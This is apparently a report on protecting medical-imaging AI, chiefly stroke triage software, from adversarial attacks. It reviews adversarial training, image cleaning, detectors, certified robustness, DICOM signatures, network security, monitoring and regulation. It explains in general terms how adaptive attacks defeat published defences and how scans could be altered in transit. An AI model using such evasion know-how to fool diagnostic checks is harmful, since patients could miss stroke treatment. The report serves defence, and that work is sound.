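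The haemorrhage detector would miss about 60 of 500 bleeds a year, instead of about 50, if adversarial training lowered its sensitivity from 90% to 88%. Those ten extra misses are more than the handful a cautious attacker might cause.

Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, used ten PGD steps for each batch of images. Each takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and the final passes over the original and perturbed images bring the total to roughly twelve times the usual amount.

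### Separate layers for altered images

Han and colleagues wanted to use adversarial training without losing accuracy on unaltered images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI slices and small patches of lung CT, with an ε of 0.005. On the X-rays, perturbations of 0.001 or less caused errors in the ordinary model, while the adversarially trained model's performance fell only slightly under attack.

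Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on unaltered MRI and CT images. The loss was smaller for the 191,027 X-rays. The CT collection had only 6,691 patches, about as many images as Xu, Yao and Qian had in the main collection for their stroke classifier. A stroke model trained on a collection of that size might therefore lose accuracy too.

Han and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch, then apply a scale and a shift learned in training. Perturbed images produce signals with a different average and spread from original images, so a single set of layers cannot fit both exactly. The researchers gave the network two sets, one for each kind of image, and shared all the other weights.

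The table compares the ordinary model with the two-set model on unaltered images.

| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lung tumour, CT | 0.952 → 0.955 | 84.6% → 89.3% | 93.3% → 87.8% |
| Torn knee ligament, MRI | 0.921 → 0.918 | 94.5% → 100% | 80.2% → 79.8% |
| Fluid around the lung, X-ray | 0.912 → 0.931 | 78.1% → 79.7% | 87.0% → 89.1% |
| Collapsed lung, X-ray | 0.865 → 0.791 | 71.4% → 56.9% | 79.5% → 99.5% |

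Han and colleagues found no significant difference in any of these measures and concluded that the two models were equally accurate. The evidence for this is good on CT but weaker on X-rays, where they tested the models on only 202 images. They counted a difference as significant only if *p* was below 0.001, so even a drop of 14.5 percentage points in sensitivity for collapsed lungs didn't count. They also set a new threshold for each model, which can trade sensitivity for specificity. A further test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution is more reassuring, because the two models had similar AUCs.

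It is less clear how a hospital would use the two sets of layers, since it wouldn't know which scans had been altered and would have to choose a set in advance. The accuracies in the table presumably come from the layers for original images, but Han and colleagues link the resistance to attack to the other set. They do not report how well the model reads perturbed images using the layers for originals, the situation a hospital would face if it chose those layers and was then attacked.

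The study's six radiologists judged saliency maps, which colour the pixels that most affect a model's answer. For 100 images of each type, they rated how well the map pointed to the disease, from 0 (no relation) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous relation). They did not diagnose patients or look for signs of an attack.

| Images | Ordinary model | Adversarial training, one set | Adversarial training, two sets |
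|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Adversarial training made the maps much more useful, which suggests that the models relied more on the diseased area and less on incidental detail. This supports the view that adversarial methods have value even without an attack. But even the best maps were mediocre guides on average, since a score of 2 meant a "doubtful" moderate relation and a 3 meant a definite but partial one.

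All these models process two-dimensional images. Han and colleagues expect adversarial training to be harder for models that process a whole CT or MRI volume, as some stroke software does.

### A CT model before and after retraining

The U-Net in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* reads CT images of a plastic phantom containing cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide, at contrast levels of 45 and 55 HU. The model predicts where a cylinder is and how confident a human observer would be that it is present, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an attack on the confidence rating as successful if the rating changed, so a successful attack didn't always make the model miss the cylinder.

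They used FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both with access to the weights. The table shows how often the attacks changed the confidence rating.

| Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, most effective size | about 75% | about 60% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 52% | 7% |

After retraining, FGSM almost never worked at an ε of 0.01 or less. Its success rate peaked at an ε of about 0.1, whereas the original model failed badly at much smaller values. The retrained model performed its normal task as well as before, and training it against attacks on the rating also made it more resistant to attacks on the location. When the researchers trained it against both kinds of attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 13% of the time.

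The fall from 52% to 7% probably overstates the benefit. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it should succeed almost every time against an undefended model. The 52% rate suggests that the attack was not working properly, perhaps because the researchers had to convert the model's continuous score into four classes before running it. The retrained model might do worse against a better attack. The FGSM results are more convincing evidence of some protection, but FGSM is a weak attack, and the researchers did not use PGD.

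The phantom's cylinders also differ from the background far more than an early infarct differs from healthy brain tissue, so a change too small to hide a cylinder could still hide an infarct.

### Cleaning the image first

A hospital could also try to remove the perturbation before the model processes the scan. One method reduces the bit depth, the number of bits that store each pixel. Eight bits allow 256 shades of grey and four allow 16, so most pixels round to the same shade with or without a slight change. But a tiny change can push a pixel near a rounding boundary a whole step up or down.

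Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so an attacker's increases and decreases to adjacent pixels partly cancel out. A median filter uses the middle value of the neighbourhood instead. Some defences also resize or blur the image by a random amount, so an attacker cannot predict exactly which image the model will receive.

All of these methods can also remove signs of a stroke. With 16 shades on the usual brain window, each shade would cover about 5 HU, but the penumbra may be only 2.6 HU darker than healthy tissue. Scanner noise would preserve part of the difference, because more of the penumbra's pixels would round down, but the software would have less information about it. Blurring has little effect on the middle of a large infarct but can dim a bleed that is only a few pixels wide.

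Yinusa and Faezipour (2025), in *A multi-layered defense against adversarial attacks in brain tumor classification*, combined adversarial training with image cleaning. Their VGG16 network sorted brain MRI images into three tumour types and "no tumour" with 96% accuracy. FGSM with an ε of 0.01 cut this to 32%, and ten steps of PGD with the same limit cut it to 13%. They then retrained the network on FGSM and PGD images, reduced the bit depth of input images to four and blurred them slightly. Accuracy rose to 54% under FGSM and 47% under PGD, still far below the original 96%.

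The table shows the share of images in each group that the network labelled correctly under attack, before and after the defence.

| True condition | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Pituitary tumour | 6% → 73% | 0% → 54% |
| Glioma | 23% → 53% | 3% → 20% |
| Meningioma | 29% → 16% | 9% → 17% |
| No tumour | 63% → 82% | 35% → 89% |

The defence helped most with pituitary tumours and healthy scans, but it made the network worse at recognising meningiomas under FGSM. The article doesn't report how many tumours the network labelled "no tumour", the key figure for missed findings, but it can be estimated from the precision figures, which show how often each label was right. Under PGD, the defence made the network much more accurate overall, but the number of tumours labelled "no tumour" rose from about 109 of 831 (13%) to about 156 (19%). Under FGSM, the share stayed at about 10%.

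Yinusa and Faezipour write that the defence did not compromise accuracy on unaltered scans, but they measured their figure of 96% before adding the defence. They also kept the bit depth and the blur fixed throughout, so the results don't show whether cleaning the scans helped or whether the benefit came entirely from adversarial training.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) separately tests two forms of image cleaning on software that outlines nodules. The random form makes five copies of the image, enlarges or shrinks each by up to 10%, and blurs each by a different amount. It then averages the model's five outputs and marks a pixel as nodule if its average probability is above 0.5. The fixed form applies one blur and one median filter, so the model runs only once.

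The researchers made each perturbed image using the undefended model and then passed it through each defence. They consider this realistic because a hospital might add a defence later without the attacker's knowledge. An outsider might not know about the defence, but an insider or anyone who reads a vendor's technical documents might.

### Detectors

A detector decides whether an image looks altered, without changing the diagnostic model. Ma and colleagues had earlier separated altered from unaltered images almost perfectly using the signals inside a network. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were neural networks that examined the image itself, and three were simpler statistical methods that used features extracted by a neural network.

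The researchers trained the detectors on images altered with the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. The table shows detection accuracy on a mix of original images and images altered with PGD at an ε of 0.004.

| Detector | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
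| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |

The ResNet detector was the best on CT and mammograms, but logistic regression beat it on MRI. The ResNet detector was also less reliable on MRI when the attack changed, with an accuracy of only 73.3% for FGSM at the same ε. Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together. If half of the images were altered, an accuracy of 90% could mean that the detector missed one altered image in five or flagged one original in five.

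Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. Joel and colleagues argue that this matters less because small perturbations also do less damage. That is reasonable for their models, but an attacker may need to change the answer for only one patient, whose scan could be borderline.

In one test on a mixture of original and altered MRI images, a diagnostic model's accuracy was 50% without a defence, 74% with a ResNet detector, 88% with adversarial training and 80% with both. Adding the detector to the adversarially trained model lowered its accuracy, probably because the detector rejected original images that the model would have read correctly.

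The 74% figure also makes the defence look somewhat better than it is, because it excludes the altered images that the detector rejected. A hospital would still have to diagnose those patients. In stroke care, a doctor would have to read each flagged scan without the software's help. This is safe if a doctor is available at once, but it removes the benefit of triage.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* describes a newer detector that needs no training. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much the diagnostic model's score changes. Noise normally has little effect on the score of an unaltered image, but it can disrupt a carefully computed perturbation, which moves the score back towards what it was before the attack. The detector repeats this eight times and raises an alarm if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation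 of the changes on unaltered images.

The researchers tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three diagnostic models and four attacks. It detected 94.8% of altered images on average and raised false alarms for 3.0% of unaltered ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM attacks on retinal photographs.

Two of the researchers' choices made attacks easier to detect. First, they discarded attacks that had failed. When they included these for one X-ray model, the detection rate was 86.1%. This matters little in practice, since a failed attack does no harm. The second choice matters more. Each attack stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, so the altered images were only just past the threshold, and a little noise can easily push them back. An attack that continued further might be harder to detect.

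A false alarm rate of 3% would also be a problem if attacks were rare. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients and an attacker alters 10 of the scans. The detector would catch nine or ten of the altered scans but also raise about 300 false alarms, so only about one warning in 33 would be genuine. Staff might soon start to ignore the warnings.

### Attacks designed around the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They used three kinds of attacker: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it worked but did not have its weights, and one who knew everything about it.

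Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. The attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Five provided no extra protection, three provided a little, and two helped only with simple images such as digits.

An ordinary test of a defence can be very misleading. One detector, a second neural network trained to recognise altered images, was 98% accurate on the digits against an attacker who did not know about it, but it failed every time against one who did. The attacker only had to look for a change that fooled both networks at once. The average change was about 10% larger than without the detector on the digits, and less than 5% larger on the pictures of everyday objects.

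These results do not apply directly to medical images. Joel and colleagues point out that altered medical images are easier to detect than altered everyday images, at least when the attacker does not try to hide the change.

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022) provides more direct evidence. Levy, Amit and colleagues, including Yisroel Mirsky, who led the CT-GAN study, rebuilt five published medical defences and confirmed that each worked roughly as reported against the original attack. They then designed an attack against each defence, keeping the same limit on the size of the perturbation. The table shows accuracy with the defence in place.

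| Defence | Images | Unaltered | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual internal signals | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Average of several models | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise removal | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist attack | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training and a detector | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
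| Adversarial training and a detector | Retinal OCT | 99.0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The lung CT result is the closest to stroke imaging. When the software averaged several models, its accuracy fell by only four points under the original attack, but it got every image wrong under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack also defeated the first detector in the table, whose AUROC for telling altered from unaltered X-rays fell from 0.97 to 0. This means that the detector rated every altered image as less suspicious than every original.

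The extra layers also failed to protect software that outlines abnormalities on brain MRI. The Dice score was 0.83 on unaltered scans, 0.40 under the original attack and 0.19 under the adaptive one.

All of these attackers had full access to the model and the defence, except in the test of built-in noise removal. There, the attacker knew the type of defence but built the perturbations on substitute models, and accuracy still fell to 3%. An attacker without the weights can therefore still do harm, although this one had the advantage of substitutes with the same design as the target.

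Levy and colleagues conclude that the defences provide no security, which is fair for the first three, but the last two made the attacker do a little more work. The researchers replaced the networks in two of the defences because the originals performed poorly on the study's data, so the developers' versions might have done somewhat better or worse.

Two of the defeated defences, one of which averaged several models, included altered images in their training. Adversarial training may still help, because its strength depends on how developers do it. A model trained on weak or outdated perturbations may learn little about resisting new ones, as researchers found in the CT phantom experiment.

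Adversarial training is also the easiest defence to test properly. The defence is in the model's weights, so an attacker who computes gradients on the retrained model accounts for it. The attacks in the CT phantom experiment appear to have used such gradients, as do those that Han and colleagues ran on adversarially trained X-ray models. In both cases, the training protected the models only against small perturbations, and a stronger attack might reduce that protection further.

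None of the other defences this report describes before Carlini and Wagner's work was tested against an attack designed to get past it. Yinusa and Faezipour report only standard FGSM and PGD attacks, and the thyroid experiment deliberately used an attacker who did not adapt to the defence. Joel and colleagues attacked the diagnostic model but not the detector.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* describes its noise-based detector as impossible to attack adaptively, but reports no attempt to do so. It argues that random noise destroys information and that an attacker would struggle to make a perturbation that survives. However, two of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner defeated also relied on randomisation and blurring. The detector may be better than those two, but this can't be known without trying to evade it.

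Even a failed adaptive attack is only limited evidence that a defence works. Carlini and Wagner found that defences often looked much stronger than they were when attacked in the most obvious way. A vendor testing its own defence has little reason to keep trying after the first attack fails, so a test by an independent team would be more convincing.

### A guarantee instead of a test

Certified robustness means there is a proof that no perturbation within a certain limit can change the model's answer. The proof holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and knows exactly how the defence works.

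Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a guarantee. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and gives the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning one. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than the radius:

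R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve to the left of a point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius therefore grows with the noise and with the agreement among the copies.

The formula follows from the fact that changing the image by a distance *d* shifts every noisy copy by *d*. Whatever the direction of the change, the share of copies with the winning answer can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This minimum is above one half, so the winning answer keeps its majority, as long as *d* is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

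The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel, which is not the same as ε. A change of 0.004 in every pixel of a 512 × 512 slice gives a distance of 0.004 × 512, or about 2.05. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1.

This invented example uses the real formula. A haemorrhage detector reads a head CT slice on the usual brain window, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The software makes 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25, or 20 HU, which is several times the noise of an ordinary scan. The detector labels all 1,000 "haemorrhage". From this finite sample, we can conclude only that *p* is at least 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. The radius is then 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62.

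That radius is too small to cover the invented attack from earlier, which changed every pixel by 0.004, a distance of 2.05. If an attacker changed every pixel equally, the guarantee would cover changes of only up to about 0.0012 per pixel, or 0.1 HU. Making 100 times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 0.95. To cover the attack with 1,000 copies, the software would need to add noise of about 67 HU to a window only 80 HU wide. A model might still find a large bleed in such an image by averaging over many pixels, but it would probably miss small ones.

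The radius is also too small for most changes that a doctor could see. Changing a single pixel from black to white exceeds it. Making a patch of 10 × 10 pixels 10 HU brighter gives a distance of 1.25, about twice the radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a visible patch, a redrawn lesion or text on the image. Such changes may not fool the model, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

Speed is another difficulty in stroke care. If the model took 10 milliseconds to read one slice, it would need five minutes to read 1,000 copies of each of 30 slices on a single processor. The hospital could use more processors or fewer copies, but fewer copies would mean a smaller radius.

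A guaranteed answer can still be wrong. If the model misses a bleed on the original scan and gives the same wrong answer for nearly all the noisy copies, the software can certify "no haemorrhage" as stable.

A large radius would be undesirable for early infarcts. Suppose the penumbra covers 5,000 pixels of a slice and is 2.6 HU darker than healthy tissue. Brightening it to match that tissue changes the slice by a distance of about 2.3. If the software guaranteed the answer "infarct" within a radius of 3, it would also have to answer "infarct" for the slice with no visible infarct. Any stroke detector that distinguishes the two slices must respond to a change of this size, so the faintness of the infarct limits how robust it can be.

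## What protects scans and software in clinical use

Nobody seems to have tested an algorithmic defence in a working hospital. A brief search of PubMed and recent preprints found no trial that connected one to a PACS or ran it on incoming patient scans. The experiments with adversarial training, image cleaning and tampering detectors described earlier all used stored images.

A hospital could test the defended software without a real attack by running it alongside its usual stroke software for several months, with the results hidden from doctors. Researchers would count the extra missed bleeds, false warnings of tampering and minutes of delay, then perturb copies of the same scans to measure the protection. Until someone does this, hospitals must rely mainly on their doctors and on ordinary computer security, which protects the scan rather than the model.

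### Signing the scan

The woman in the earlier example had her plain CT at 10:25. The scanner could add a digital signature to each image file before sending it. DICOM has offered this option since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020).

A signature starts with a hash, the short code that Finlayson and colleagues wanted to store for each image. A hash alone is weak protection if it travels with the scan, because an attacker who alters the pixels can also replace the hash. Under DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), the signer therefore encrypts the hash with a private key, a secret number without which nobody can produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and a certificate in the file identifies that key's owner.

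Suppose, using tiny, invented numbers, that the hash of one CT slice is 4, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The scanner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and stores 16 as the signature. The stroke software computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4. It then hashes the slice it received and accepts the slice because that hash is also 4.

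If an attacker perturbs the slice and its hash becomes 5, the check fails because the signature still gives 4. To pass, the attacker would have to replace the signature with 14, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 33, and that calculation requires the private key. Anyone could work out the key in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no known method can factor in a useful time on today's computers.

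Unlike the algorithmic defences, this check detects changes of any size or type equally reliably, whether they alter one pixel by 1 HU, erase a tumour or hide text. Knowing how the check works doesn't help an attacker.

A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since it was signed. If an attacker alters the raw data before reconstruction or takes over the scanner's computer, the scanner hashes and signs the altered image, so the signature check still succeeds.

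Many scanners cannot digitally sign images. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposed remedy in which a small computer receives images from the scanner, signs them and forwards them to the archive. The images are still unsigned on their way from the scanner to that computer. *Cybersecurity Challenges for Medical Imaging* (2020) describes an attacker who hides a small computer on the network to intercept images and add or remove lesions. If the attacker installed it between the scanner and the signing computer, the hospital would sign the forged scan.

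Timing also matters when a person signs the scan. The 2024 edition of DICOM's security profiles includes an optional signature that shows the pixels have not changed since the image was created. Another type shows that the pixels are the ones a technician or doctor saw when approving the image. A doctor who cannot see a perturbation might approve a scan that was perturbed before signing, and the signature would then show only that the doctor approved those pixels.

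An attacker can also delete a signature. If a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, an altered scan without a signature looks like any other unsigned scan. Software could treat a missing signature as suspicious, but if it refused to read the scan, it would not alert doctors to a possible stroke, which is what the attacker wanted. It would be safer to process the scan anyway and ask a doctor to read it immediately.

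Harmless changes can also invalidate a signature. Zhang, Ge and colleagues note in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft for the DICOM committee, that some compressed formats allow the pixel data to be divided differently, which can make the signature check fail. Removing the patient's name before a hospital sends a scan to an outside server also invalidates any signature that covers the name.

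The same draft proposes replacing outdated technology. DICOM signatures still use a certificate format that most certificate issuers no longer support, and the rules still permit the older hash methods MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have made different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, but matching the hash of an existing scan is much harder, so this weakness does not give an attacker an easy way to alter a scan undetected.

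RSNA recommends both signing images automatically at capture and adding invisible watermarks, which hide information in the pixels. Watermarks are harder to remove than signatures, but Eichelberg and colleagues point out that they reduce image quality and that nobody has standardised them. A neural network might also learn to respond to the watermark instead of the disease, which is a particular concern with faint early infarcts.

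### From the network to the phone

After the scan, the files travel across the hospital's network to the PACS. DICOM connections can use TLS, the encryption that protects most websites. Eavesdroppers cannot read the encrypted data, and the receiver rejects data altered in transit. If both machines must present certificates, an intruder's computer cannot pose as the scanner. TLS would have made it much harder for Mirsky and colleagues to intercept readable scans in their hospital test.

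TLS protects a scan only while it is being sent, because the archive decrypts what it receives. Encrypting the stored files keeps their contents from someone who steals a disk, but not from an intruder who logs in with a valid password. Access control can limit what that intruder does. For example, a radiologist may need to view every head CT but rarely needs permission to overwrite one. These limits are less useful against an administrator who has permission to change files.

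Logs can show which account replaced a file and when, but they don't prevent tampering, and an attacker who can edit them can remove the evidence. Until 2004, the DICOM standard gave workstations no way to send the archive the identity of the user requesting a scan, according to Eichelberg and colleagues. They also warn that the log server is an attractive target.

The stroke software then receives its copy of the scan. It could check the scanner's signature to detect changes made on the network or in the archive. But after the check it has to work on unencrypted pixels, which an intruder on the software's computer could perturb. Allowing only approved programs to run on that computer would make this harder.

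Access control should also cover the model file, because an attacker who copies the weights can carry out a white-box attack.

The last step is the alert to a specialist's phone. An attacker who can block this alert doesn't need to alter the image. Encryption would expose changes to an alert but could not restore a blocked one. If the system logged a confirmation from the phone for each alert, staff could see when one had not arrived and call the specialist.

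Alerts also need the right patient's name. Hospital systems often exchange patient details in a format called HL7, and *Cybersecurity Challenges for Medical Imaging* notes that HL7 itself has no protection against manipulated messages. Someone could send a false message that renames a patient or merges two patients' records. The software might then find the blockage correctly but direct the specialist to the wrong person.

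### How widely hospitals use these protections

Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that hospitals might use DICOM's security features when sending images elsewhere, but did not commonly use them in routine internal work. They explained that hospitals don't ask for signatures and encryption because most of their other devices lack them, and vendors don't add these features because few customers ask. They also found no well-accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically across a PACS network.

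In the talk *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, Clunie (2024), the editor of the DICOM standard, described integrity checks such as hashes and signatures as "unusual, unnecessary, expensive". He said that reliable transport and storage are usually deemed sufficient in practice. That may be reasonable for accidental damage to files, but it does not address someone who deliberately alters a scan and sends it through a reliable system.

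Eichelberg and colleagues, like Clunie, give expert judgements rather than survey results, but these make it unlikely that hashes protect most hospital images in the way van Ginneken described. Finlayson and colleagues were closer to correct when they wrote that medicine has no universally shared way to verify data, although imaging does have a standard for this, and the problem is its limited use.

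In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves analysed 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone could reach over the internet in November and December 2025. Only five, or 0.14%, used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM. Nearly all, 99.56%, accepted connections addressed to a default name, which suggests that they did not check the names machines use to identify themselves.

These figures probably make hospitals in general look worse than they are. A hospital that leaves an imaging server open to the internet is likely to have neglected other precautions too, and some servers may use encryption on a different port. Of the 334 identifiable organisations, 231 were in health care, according to HIPAA Journal. Huq and Alves also work for a company that sells security products. Their results show that many exposed servers lack basic protection, but they don't measure what share of hospitals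 encrypt their scans.

Opinions differ on who is responsible for securing DICOM. In AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity remains a problem in radiology*, Oleg Pianykh of Massachusetts General Hospital says that DICOM's security features came too late, after hospitals had already installed devices without them. According to Digital Health Insights, the trade body that maintains DICOM replies that the protocol is not inherently insecure and that safe use depends on vendors and health systems. DICOM's *Security* page says the standard "merely facilitates the use of encryption but does not mandate it".

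NIST, the American standards agency, has published a worked example of a secured PACS, so technology is not the main obstacle. Eichelberg and colleagues consider the remaining problem to be mostly funding, installation and maintenance.

### What doctors and monitoring could catch

A doctor who reads every scan, flagged or not, can catch some attacks that a signature cannot. If someone perturbs a scan before the scanner signs it, the signature is valid, but the doctor can still see the bleed. Checking the signature helps when someone erases the bleed from an archived scan, which the doctor may not notice. Neither safeguard works if an attacker convincingly erases the bleed before the scanner signs the scan.

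A doctor's reading of the scan is most useful when the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer. In the e-CTA experiment, clinicians' readings changed when they saw the software's output, so a doctor who first sees "no LVO detected" is not a fully independent check.

Hospitals can also monitor how often the software flags a scan. Suppose a hospital scans 400 patients with suspected stroke each month and the software normally flags 60 of them. The monthly count would typically vary by about seven by chance, so staff might investigate if it fell below 46.

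Tracking the number of flags would quickly expose an attack that affected every patient. If an attacker added a universal perturbation that suppressed every flag, the usual two flags a day would fall to none. Three days in a row without a flag would occur by chance only about once in 400 such periods. But if the attacker suppressed the flag for one chosen patient, the monthly total would be 59 instead of 60, and nobody would notice.

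Reviewing individual missed cases gives the hospital a better chance of finding such an attack. When a doctor sees a bleed that the software did not flag, staff can save the case and look for the cause. At a hospital with 500 bleeds a year, software with 90% sensitivity would miss about one a week, so staff could examine each one.

Running the software again on the same file would probably give the same wrong answer, whether or not anyone had altered the file. The reviewer also needs a copy from another point on the route from the scanner to the software. If the software flags the scanner's copy but not the one it first received, something changed the file in between. That could be tampering or an ordinary conversion error, and the signature and logs could help distinguish them. The hospital has to keep the exact file the software received, because the archived copy may be unaltered.

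The review depends on somebody finding the bleed. If the doctor misses it too, the hospital may discover the error only when the patient gets worse or has another scan. By then the scanner may have deleted its copy of the original scan. A targeted attack can leave clear evidence, but the hospital can find that evidence only if it has a reason to look and has kept the right files.

### What American and European rules require

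In 2022, the US Congress added Section 524B to the federal drug and device law. It requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to show "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" before selling them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, gives advice on securing medical devices. It replaced a June 2025 version, partly to match a new quality management regulation, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. Its recommendations are not binding, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* reports that the agency's cybersecurity guidance does not mandate specific technical measures. The guidance therefore doesn't require vendors to reach a stated level of adversarial robustness.

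The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals more directly with diagnostic models, but it is a draft marked "Not for implementation". A copy stored in July 2026 was still a draft, and a brief search found no final version. The FDA has put it on a secondary list of guidance to finish. It may also be dropped, because the agency's commissioner said in January 2026 that he planned to eliminate at least half of the FDA's software and digital health guidance, but did not name the documents. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* reports that he also stressed monitoring products after they go on sale.

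Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures against adversarial inputs, which the Act calls "adversarial examples". The Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify a perturbation size (ε) or a particular attack that a product must withstand.

These obligations now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Cobalt. Another law firm, Cooley, reports that the delay comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Cobalt attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards, which could eventually define how to test robustness.

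The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing, also a law firm, reports that a proposed revision of EU medical device law would make the device rules the primary framework. Article 15 might then affect stroke software less directly.

A regulator would find it difficult to set a numerical requirement, because it would have to specify the CT window and the attack as well as ε. A vendor could still report its own results without waiting for a common standard.

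Hospitals can already get some security information before they buy a product. DICOM recommends reading the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, which describes a product's protections. A separate DICOM conformance statement lists the security profiles a product supports, and Pianykh warns that some PACS products support none.

Neither document is designed to report how accurately a diagnostic model reads altered scans. A hospital can look for this in the summary the FDA publishes when it clears a product, and ask the vendor for anything missing. The most useful figures would be the model's sensitivity for each type of stroke before and after an adaptive attack, along with the perturbation size in HU.
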